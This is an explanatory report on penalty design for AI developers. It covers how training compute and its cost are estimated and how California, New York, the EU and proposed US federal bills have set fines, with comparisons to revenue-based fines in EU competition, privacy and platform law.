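# Penalty design for AI developers when training compute is hard to verify

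## What is a compute-based fine?

A compute-based fine is a penalty calculated as a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train an AI model. Models such as those in chatbots get their abilities from training, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training data well. Training the largest models now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Laws usually base fines on a company's revenue, the profit it made by breaking the rule, or a fixed sum written into the statute, but a few AI bills base them on the computing cost.

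The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed and the governor vetoed, would have allowed fines based on the cost of a model's training compute. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test that the bill required, and the model then helped someone damage a water company's systems. California's attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the model's compute cost, and up to 30% for a later violation. If the compute cost $200 million, the maximum first fine would be $20 million. But nobody outside the company knows the cost, and if it was really $300 million, the maximum should have been $30 million. Any error in the cost figure causes a proportional error in the maximum fine, so we need to know how accurately the cost can be determined before we can judge whether 10% is a lot.

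### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold used in several laws and bills, would take more than half a million of these chips a week, even at top speed.

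No meter on the finished model shows the total, so people estimate it, in one of two ways. The first works from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text (a short word, or part of a long one) that it trains on. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the figure of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four.

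Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers publish nearly everything about it. The larger version has 32 billion parameters, and its main training stage covered 5.5 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). At six operations per parameter per token, that stage took about 1.06 × 10^24 operations.

The formula is approximate but usually good enough. It leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result (3.8 × 10^25) with a detailed count (4.06 × 10^25) and find a gap of about 6%. The error can be much larger for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, because only those active parameters should go into the formula. *Buy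 versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss as having 120 billion parameters, of which 5 billion are active, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of 24.

The second method works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The third term is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. In language model training, they typically achieve between 20% and 60% of their theoretical speed.

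Olmo 3's main training stage took about 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, for a total of roughly 977,000 chip-hours, or 3.5 billion chip-seconds. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on estimating compute, puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second, and Ettinger and colleagues report that training ran at about 41% of peak. Multiplying the chip-seconds by 41% of the peak rate gives 1.43 × 10^24 operations, 35% more than the first method gave for the same training run.

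The first hardware estimate was about a quarter too high because it applied the 41% figure to all 44.5 days. That figure is accurate for the chips when training was going well, but the 44.5 days include crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, the same chip-hours would have covered 6.9 trillion tokens, but the model was trained on only 5.5 trillion. The chips therefore averaged something closer to 33% of peak over the whole period, which lowers the hardware estimate to 1.14 × 10^24, within 8% of the other one. Most of the remaining difference is probably the work that the six-times formula leaves out.

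Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, with some inputs guessed. The European Commission asks developers for an estimate they believe to be accurate within 30%.

### From chip-hours to dollars

The dollar base for a compute-based fine is the number of chip-hours used multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. Ettinger and colleagues make this calculation for Olmo 3. They count 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model. That is 1.38 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. A 10% fine on that base could reach $275,000.

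Both factors are less certain than they appear. The 56 days include the later stages of training and the testing between stages, while the main stage alone would cost just under $2 million at the same price. Including development work changes the figure much more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts the final training runs of the whole Olmo 3 family at 1.49 million chip-hours, and all its development, including experiments and failed runs, at 8.34 million. The price is also an assumption. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, uses a range of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for H800s, a close relative of the H100. A developer that owns its chips pays no hourly price. Senate Bill 1047 got around this by valuing the compute at average cloud rental prices at the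 time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid. A court could therefore more or less look up the price, but it would have to get the quantity from the developer.

Denain and Wu's inputs give a range for the cost of a run of 10^26 operations in 2026, which has no single market price. They assume that developers achieve 15% to 35% of peak speed in the main stage of training, on chips with the same peak of 989 trillion operations per second.

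| Share of peak achieved | Chip-hours needed | At $1.50 an hour | At $2.00 an hour | At $3.00 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 million | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |
| 25% | 112 million | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million |
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |

The largest fine at 10% could therefore be anywhere from $12 million to $56 million, even when everyone agrees on the number of operations in the run. Other plausible assumptions would widen this range. For example, training with less precise 8-bit numbers raises the chips' peak speed by about half on the figures that Denain and Wu use, and would cut every cost in the table by about a third if the chips stayed equally busy.

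Older cost estimates should be used with care. In 2024, Senate Bill 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a cost of $100 million, which is now slightly below the lowest cost in the table. That same year, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. They had not reached that level as of July 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data and finds that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Those estimates spread the purchase price of the hardware over its working life and add the cost of electricity. A fine based on cloud rental prices would probably start from a higher figure, since rental prices also include the provider's margin.

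### Trigger, base, rate and cap

Any proportional fine has four parts, which arguments about compute-based fines often confuse. The trigger is the conduct that makes a developer liable. The penalty base is the quantity that the law takes a percentage of, the penalty rate is that percentage, and the cap is the maximum fine.

In Senate Bill 1047, the trigger was a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The base was the cost of the training compute at cloud prices. The 10% figure was both the rate and the cap, because the bill allowed a penalty "not exceeding" 10% of the base, so a court could have imposed 1% or much less. Other laws put the cap in a separate clause, as a sum of money, which matters when the base is uncertain. If the fine were exactly 10% of the base with a separate cap of $15 million, the cheapest run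 in the table above would lead to a fine of $12 million and the most expensive to a fine of $15 million, so most of the uncertainty about the base would no longer affect the fine.

A law can also use compute as a coverage threshold, which decides whether the law applies to a developer. Senate Bill 1047 used compute both ways. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", and it based the fine on the cost of the compute. Coverage thresholds are far more common than compute-based fines. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's later law, SB 53, covers developers based on compute and applies stricter duties to those with revenue above $500 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Its fines depend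 on neither compute nor revenue. A California Legislature bill analysis lists a flat maximum of $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft.

Measurement errors matter more when compute is the base for a fine than when it only determines whether a developer is above a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, spends $300 million on the compute, and underestimates the amount by 30%. The developer is still covered, because 2.1 × 10^26 is far above the threshold, but a fine of 10% of compute cost would be $9 million too low. With a threshold, only developers close to it have much reason to care how compute is counted. With a compute-based fine, every developer that expects to pay one has a reason to care, and larger models give them more reason.

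Nearly all of the literature is about compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but generally not as the only basis for deciding which safety measures a developer must take. They also think the exact method of measurement is not critical, given that the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. That seems right for sorting models into two groups, but it doesn't carry over to a fine, because the amount owed depends on exactly how the compute is measured.

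### Why lawmakers like compute, and who can see it

Still, several of compute's advantages carry over to fines. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts and can know it before release, so the figure exists by the time anything goes wrong. Compute grows with the scale of a project, so a fine set as a percentage of it would be small for a university laboratory and large for the biggest companies. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers could check the amount without learning a developer's trade secrets. A fine based on compute cost can also reach a developer that may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training before selling anything, when a percentage of its revenue would be almost nothing.

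Usually, only the developer can see all the compute used to train a model. According to Erben and colleagues, developers seldom report training compute, and when they do, they often don't explain how they calculated it. Any company spending that much on training certainly keeps careful internal accounts, though. The six-times formula requires the model's design and the size of its training data, which companies keep secret. The hardware method needs less sensitive information, so Erben and colleagues prefer it for regulation. But a cloud provider's records cover only the chips the developer rented from it, and total chip use does not show how much computing went into each model.

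Published dollar figures can also mislead. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) cites the widely quoted $6 million budget of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. That figure excludes the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3.

A fine under a bill like California's would be based on the cost of training one particular model, which company accounts may not report. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed spending $141 million and $216 million on compute for research and development over the periods that Denain and Wu examined, but their filings do not break those totals down by model. Denain and Wu used what the companies had published about each model to estimate that final training runs made up about 23% of the spending at MiniMax and 12% at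 Z.ai. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, they could only narrow the cost to a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $51 million. A fine of 10% of that cost could be anywhere from about $500,000 to $5 million.

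## Which AI laws and bills have tied fines to compute, and what replaced them?

Lawmakers in California and New York drafted fines set as a percentage of compute cost, but neither fine became law. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024, and New York's legislators replaced the percentages with fixed amounts before passing theirs in 2025. Each state now has a law with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The EU bases its maximum fine on turnover, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would set fines of up to $1 million a day.

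### California's Senate Bill 1047

In June 2024, Senate Bill 1047 based its fines on a broader set of costs than the final version did. The maximum fines were 10% and 30% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Development costs could include training data and abandoned experiments as well as the training run. Developing Olmo 3 took more than five times the chip-hours of its final training runs, according to Morrison and colleagues' figures, so the choice of base could matter more than the choice between 10% and 30%.

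The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had already agreed to rework the enforcement provisions with another committee. The final version narrowed the base for fines to the cost of the training compute.

Amendments announced on August 15, 2024 then restricted compute-based fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change responded to "stakeholder concerns about premature enforcement". A developer that never wrote the required safety plan, but whose model caused no harm and posed no imminent threat, would have paid no compute-based fine. The attorney general could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

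The same amendments removed the penalty of perjury from the compliance statements developers had to file each year, although existing law on giving false documents to a public agency still applied. This made little difference to the penalty base, because the statements did not have to include compute cost. In the final text, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the statements covered the model's risks and how a senior officer had checked compliance. The yearly independent audits covered the same safety duties. Cloud providers had to record who their largest customers were and how they paid, but not how many chip-hours they used.

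Nobody would have told the attorney general the compute cost in advance. The bill relied on the developer's own assessment to decide whether it covered a model, but it did not name anyone to calculate the compute cost for fines. The attorney general and the developer could have argued in court over the number of chip-hours.

The bill also left room for argument about whose compute to count. It covered some models made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, if the fine-tuning compute cost more than $10 million. The penalty clause referred to the computing power "used to train the covered model", which could mean the fine-tuning alone or the original training as well. If a company spent $12 million fine-tuning a model that had cost another developer $200 million to train, the maximum first fine would have been $1.2 million under the first reading and $21.2 million under the second.

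Besides the compute-based fine, the attorney general could have sought damages, punitive damages and legal fees, none of which depend on compute. Cloud providers and auditors that broke their own duties under the bill would have faced fines with fixed caps of $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. This objection did not concern how the bill calculated fines.

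### New York's reported total

On March 5, 2025, Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. Its penalty rates, 5% for a first violation and 15% for later ones, were lower than those in California's bill, but they applied to a larger base, the total compute cost of all the developer's frontier models. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced from such a model by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one.

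For a developer with five frontier models that cost $200 million each, New York's maximum first fine would have been $50 million, compared with $20 million in California for a violation involving one of those models. New York could also have fined a developer for a violation that caused no harm. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and reporting one a day late could in principle have led to the maximum fine, although a court could have imposed much less.

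New York also dealt with the problem that California had left open, by requiring developers to report every year the compute cost on which fines would be based. Each developer had to calculate this cost from average US cloud prices at the start of each model's training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training", and send the updated total to the attorney general with its yearly audit report. The penalty clause applied the percentage to the total "as reported by the large developer", so the attorney general would not have had to reconstruct the number for each case.

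The developer therefore controlled both the quantity and the price. The bill did not name a price index. At a 5% rate, using a price of $1.50 per chip-hour instead of $3.00 would have lowered the maximum fine by more than $8 million for the run of 112 million chip-hours in the previous section's table.

It is unclear whether the auditor would have checked the compute cost figure. The auditor had to assess compliance with a section of the bill that required developers to file the figure and banned them from knowingly making false or misleading statements in required documents. On a broad reading, that covered the figure's accuracy. The audit report had to describe the developer's steps to comply, its internal controls and any violations the auditor identified, but the list of required contents did not mention compute cost. The developer submitted the figure separately, so an auditor could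 probably have confirmed that it was filed without recalculating it.

The bill also had no fallback figure for calculating a fine when a developer had not reported its total. A developer that had just crossed the coverage threshold might not have filed yet, or a developer might refuse to file at all.

The other problem was false reporting. If a developer reported a total of $700 million when the true figure was $1 billion, its maximum first fine for a safety violation would have fallen from $50 million to $35 million. Knowingly filing the false number was a separate violation, but that penalty was also a percentage of the reported total. It could still have reached $105 million, or 15%, if a court treated the false filing as a subsequent violation. The attorney general might also have argued that a total nobody could reasonably have reached did not count as one reported under the law. Both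 the separate penalty and this argument would have required someone to discover the true total first.

Both states' bills also allowed courts to look past corporate structures that developers had set up to avoid liability.

### The switch to fixed amounts

The RAISE Act no longer included a compute-based fine when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. The amended Assembly bill, A6453-B, based fines on severity, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also dropped the yearly compute filing and the independent audit.

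The new amounts equal 5% and 15% of $200 million, so the amendment left the maximum fines unchanged for a developer whose frontier models had cost that much in total. It cut the maximum first fine from $50 million to $10 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion, and raised it from about $5 million to $10 million for one just above the $100 million coverage threshold.

The amended bill still used compute cost as a threshold for which models it covered, but defined that cost more precisely. It counted only the compute in a model's "final training run" and used average *published* cloud prices. Both changes would have reduced disputes about the size of a fine, but the same version of the bill stopped basing fines on compute.

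Neither version of the bill gives a reason for no longer basing fines on compute costs, and neither do the law firms' later accounts, which mostly start from the $10 million figure. Legislators may have wanted a simpler rule, since a fixed maximum doesn't require developers to report their compute costs or anyone to check them. But they may equally have wanted to lower the fines for the largest developers, or to give everyone a predictable maximum.

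The next reduction came from an agreement between Governor Kathy Hochul and legislators to amend the RAISE Act, which she signed on December 19, 2025. The agreed fines were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Hochul reportedly preferred a flat maximum of $1 million, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The firm also quotes a passage from her signing memo that covers published safety frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and a new state office to receive them, but not the size of the fines.

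Hochul signed the amended law on March 27, 2026, according to another law firm's summary, Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The amended law also removed compute cost from the coverage rules. It still applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its stricter duties now apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates (companies under common ownership or control). Both law firms describe the earlier version of the law as requiring yearly independent audits. The text of A6453-B has no such requirement, so the audit requirement seems to have been dropped along with the compute-based fine rather than in the 2026 amendments.

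The $1 million figure and the $500 million threshold match California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 as a narrower successor to SB 1047. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the closer match could make it easier for large developers to comply in both states.

California cut its fine from $10 million to $1 million in the final weeks of the session. The same Assembly committee, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the cut among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The others included dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee does not connect the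 lower fine to any one opponent. Anthropic, a frontier developer that would have to comply, supported the bill.

New York's two reductions together lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million for every covered developer. Under the March 2025 text, the maximum would have been about $5 million for the smallest covered developer and $50 million for one with $1 billion in compute costs. Whether either version would deter a large developer depends on what it gains by breaking the rules and how likely the state is to find out.

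New York also added a smaller, daily fine. A large developer has to file a statement every two years naming its owners, offices and contact people. If it operates in the state without a current statement, the new office can charge it $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The statement does not include compute, but Cooley notes that the office has broad authority to write rules and can consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could conceivably ask for compute figures again without a new law.

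SB 53's fines don't reach every developer that the law covers. Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the California fine as applying to large frontier developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold. A start-up could spend $1 billion on compute, have no customers or wealthy affiliates, and owe nothing for failing to publish a required report. Under SB 1047, the same start-up could have owed tens of millions of dollars, but only if its violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

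### Turnover in the EU and daily fines in Congress

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, including one with no revenue. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. It must also give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission sets out the detailed procedure in separate rules.

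Under Article 101, a company that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission an incorrect answer to a formal request can face the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's main rules. The EU uses training compute as a coverage threshold. If a company understated its compute by 30%, the maximum fine for doing so would still be 3% of its turnover, whereas under New York's first draft, the understatement would also have reduced the fine.

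The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make fines depend on how long a violation lasts. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, with Representative Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a developer that broke the transparency, audit or reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal attorney general or any participating state attorney general could sue for the fine. The maximum would rise to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an emergency order to restrict a dangerous model, and deliberate disobedience would be a crime.

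At $1 million a day, the fine for a single violation could reach $20 million after 20 days, the same as a 10% fine on a $200 million training run. A court would need to know when the violation started and ended, but not what the developer had spent. Those dates are usually easy to establish for an overdue report, but harder for a violation like weak security, which a developer may not have noticed for months.

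The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) uses AI spending only to decide which developers have to follow its stricter rules. A "large" developer needs more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A "very large" one needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. The spending includes development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company treats the costs in its accounts. The definition has no exclusion for labour, unlike California's penalty base of June 2024, and it doesn't require anyone to divide a company's spending between individual models.

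These fines come from the July version of the bill, which Trahan has since revised, without Obernolte as a formal co-lead. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised bill with two newer proposals and note that it would leave stronger state laws in place. The July version would have blocked new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models, with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among its intended targets. Their comparison does not cover whether the revised bill keeps the daily fines, so the $1 million figure may no longer be current.

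The newer proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues give no fine amounts for either, but they describe other sanctions. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A refusal could cost far more than any of the state fines, because the developer could not sell a model it had already paid to train. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That liability would presumably depend on the harm done, not on what the model cost to train. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

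The table applies the known formulas to a hypothetical developer that has $5 billion in annual revenue and has trained five frontier models, each with a compute cost of $200 million. The developer commits one violation involving one model.

| Law or bill | Status | Maximum fine | Maximum first fine for this developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $20 million |
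| New York RAISE Act, first text | Replaced, 2025 | 5% of total reported compute cost, then 15% | $50 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Amended, 2026 | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enforceable from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
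| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $150 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Proposed, since revised | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million if it lasts 30 days |

The EU's maximum is the highest here because the developer earns a lot relative to its compute costs. If it earned $100 million a year, the EU maximum would drop to €15 million, and SB 53's fine would no longer apply to it. The two compute-based fines would stay at $20 million and $50 million.

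### Enforcement so far

No compute-based fine has become law, so no court has had to calculate one. There is no precedent for how a judge would choose a cloud price, divide chip-hours between models or treat a developer's own estimate.

None of the fines that became law seems to have been imposed yet. SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, and the Commission has been able to impose fines under Article 101 since August 2, 2026. New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027.

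Courts could strike down the state laws, or Congress could override them. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the White House has urged Congress to override such laws. The law firm Cooley advises developers to keep complying with both states' laws unless Congress or the courts intervene.

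## How are fines set as a share of revenue in other industries?

European regulators have based fines on revenue for decades, first in competition law and later in data protection and the regulation of online platforms. Most of these laws use a company's total revenue only to cap the fine. Competition law also uses revenue to calculate the fine, starting from sales of the product involved in the violation. Total revenue appears in a company's audited accounts, but sales of a single product may not, so measuring the two raises different problems.

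### Competition fines, step by step

The European Commission fines companies that abuse a dominant position or form cartels, which are agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. It adopted its current method for setting these fines in 2006, and its *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) explains the steps.

To set an antitrust fine, the European Commission starts with the company's annual sales of the product concerned, usually in the last full year of the violation. It multiplies a percentage of those sales by the number of years the violation lasted. The percentage can be up to 30%, depending on how serious the violation was, and is usually 15% to 20% for a cartel. Cartel members also pay an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's sales, so that even a cartel lasting a few months is expensive.

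basic amount = affected sales × (gravity percentage × years + entry percentage)

The Commission can then increase the fine for ringleaders, repeat offenders and companies that obstruct its investigation, or reduce it for companies that played a small part. A repeat offence can increase the fine by up to 100%, according to Mondaq's *New Commission Guidelines on Fines*. The fine for each infringement cannot exceed 10% of the company's total annual turnover.

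Suppose a company sold €100 million of a product in the last year of a five-year cartel, and the Commission sets both the gravity percentage and the entry fee at 20% of those sales. The basic amount is €120 million, made up of €100 million for the five years and a €20 million entry fee. If the company's total turnover is €800 million, the cap reduces the fine to €80 million. A more diversified company with the same sales of the product and a total turnover of €10 billion would pay the full €120 million.

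As with a compute-based fine, a cap can keep errors in the base from changing the fine. If the Commission counted only €70 million of affected sales, the larger company's fine would fall to €84 million, but the smaller company would still pay €80 million.

The Commission applies reductions for cooperation after the cap. The first cartel member to provide enough evidence can avoid the fine entirely, and the next can get up to 50% off. A 50% reduction would lower the smaller company's fine from €80 million to €40 million. If the Commission applied the reduction before the cap, the company would pay €60 million. Companies that settle get another 10% off, and the Commission can occasionally reduce a fine that would seriously threaten a company's survival. The EU's General Court can also raise or lower the final amount, as the law firm Skadden's *Fining policy and principles* (2015) explains.

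Before 2006, the European Commission started from a lump sum based on the gravity of the violation and added 10% for each year, according to a question-and-answer text from the time, *Boeteregeling voor misbruik van monopoliepositie vernieuwd*. The fine for a five-year cartel was therefore about one and a half times the lump sum, whereas the current method multiplies the yearly amount by five. The Commission changed the method because it produced fines that were too low for large companies, especially those in long-running cartels covering a lot of sales. By contrast, New York's legislators replaced percentages with fixed amounts in 2025.

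Affected sales are a reasonable base for cartel fines because they are related to what the cartel gained. The Commission cites a set of cartels in which the median price increase was 15% to 20%. If the cartel in the example raised prices by 20%, about €17 million of the company's €100 million in yearly sales came from the overcharge, or €83 million over five years at constant sales. That is less than the uncapped fine and slightly more than the capped one. Compute cost is less closely related to harm. A model that cost twice as much to train may well be more capable, but skipping a safety test on it won't necessarily do twice the damage.

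California's use of one model's costs to set the fine resembles the Commission's use of one product's sales. New York's first draft used the costs of all a developer's models, which is closer to using total turnover. Developers would find it harder to reduce the combined costs by moving costs between models, but the fine would also depend on models that had nothing to do with the violation.

### Data protection fines

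The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has two maximum fines. For violations such as poor security, the maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For more fundamental violations, such as using personal data without a legal basis, it is €20 million or 4%. In both cases, the percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million.

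National regulators impose these fines, and until recently each had a lot of freedom in how to calculate them. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) gives them a common method with five steps:

1. Identify the conduct and decide whether it counts as one violation or several.
2. Choose a starting amount based on the type of violation, its seriousness and the company's turnover.
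3. Raise or lower the amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
4. Check the result against the legal maximum.
5. Consider whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if necessary.

The second step sets a starting amount based on how serious the violation is. The fine starts at up to 10% of the legal maximum for a violation of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium, and 20% to 100% for high. A company with a turnover of €3 billion can be fined at most €120 million for using data without a legal basis. If the regulator rated the violation as medium, the fine would start between €12 million and €24 million.

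Small companies face the same fixed maximum fine as much larger ones, so the regulator can reduce their starting amounts. The table applies the Board's percentages to the most serious violations, which carry a maximum fine of €20 million.

| Annual turnover | Share of the starting amount kept | Highest starting amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2% to 0.4% | €80,000 |
| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3% to 2% | €400,000 |
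| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5% to 10% | €2 million |
| €50 million to €100 million | 8% to 20% | €4 million |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15% to 50% | €10 million |
| €250 million to €500 million | 40% to 100% | €20 million |

The highest starting amount in every row is exactly 4% of turnover, so in practice the Board has extended the 4% limit to smaller companies that the law formally exposes to a €20 million fine.

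For an AI developer with a turnover of €2 million that has spent €300 million on training compute, the reduction would lower the starting amount for a serious privacy violation to at most €80,000. A fine of 10% of compute cost would be €30 million. But the regulator doesn't have to apply the reduction, and could start at the full €20 million if a smaller fine would not deter violations.

Regulators can also consider what a company gained from a violation. In one of the Board's invented examples, a small credit rating agency illegally charges people for access to their own data. The regulator raises the fine from €100,000 to €130,000 because the agency profited from the violation. The Board doesn't give a formula for this increase, and it warns regulators not to treat the percentages in its examples as precedents.

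The maximum fine is based on turnover in the financial year before the regulator's final decision, even if the violation happened much earlier. If a developer's turnover was €100 million when it broke the rules and €2 billion in the year before the decision, its maximum fine for a serious violation would rise from €20 million to €80 million. The compute cost of a finished model does not change in this way.

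### Platform fines and the distance from the cap

Two newer EU laws regulate online platforms. The Digital Services Act covers matters such as illegal content and misleading design, and its maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat their users and business customers, and its maximum is 10%, or 20% if a company repeats the same or a similar violation within eight years. Under both laws, a company that gives the European Commission incorrect information can owe up to 1% of turnover, and one that ignores certain orders can owe up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Neither law has a fixed alternative like the GDPR's €20 million, so a company without turnover would have a maximum fine of zero.

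Regulators rarely come close to these caps when they fine very large companies. The table compares six fines from 2025 and early 2026 with the caps that would apply based on each group's 2024 revenue, converted at about $1.08 to the euro. Google, Apple and Meta publish their revenue, while the figures for X and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, come from press reports.

| Company and date | Law | Fine | Group revenue | Cap | Fine as a share of the cap |
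|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2025 | Competition law | €2.95 billion | €324 billion | €32 billion | 9% |
| Apple, April 2025 | Digital Markets Act | €500 million | €361 billion | €36 billion | 1.4% |
| Meta, April 2025 | Digital Markets Act | €200 million | €152 billion | €15 billion | 1.3% |
| TikTok, May 2025 | GDPR | €530 million | about €143 billion | €5.7 billion | 9% |
| X, December 2025 | Digital Services Act | €120 million | about €2.5 billion | €150 million | 80% |
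| Free Mobile, January 2026 | GDPR | €27 million | about €10 billion | €400 million | 7% |

Six cases are too few to establish a typical percentage, and the violations differ a lot. But the fines on Apple and Meta were each about 0.1% of the group's yearly revenue, under a law that allows fines of up to 10%.

When fines are this far below the cap, the exact turnover hardly matters. If Alphabet, Google's parent company, had earned 10% less, the cap on Google's fine would have fallen from €32 billion to €29 billion, still far above the €2.95 billion the Commission imposed. A fine could more easily come close to a compute-based maximum of $20 million. A court could impose a $15 million fine on a base of $200 million, but not if the developer persuaded it that the base was only $140 million, because the maximum would then be $14 million.

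X is the exception in the table, but only if the cap is based on X's own revenue. Elon Musk controlled both X and SpaceX, which had revenue of about $13 billion in 2024 by outside estimates. EU officials reportedly considered counting the revenue of Musk's other companies. Adding SpaceX's revenue would have raised the cap to roughly €870 million, making the fine about 14% of the cap.

### Whose revenue counts?

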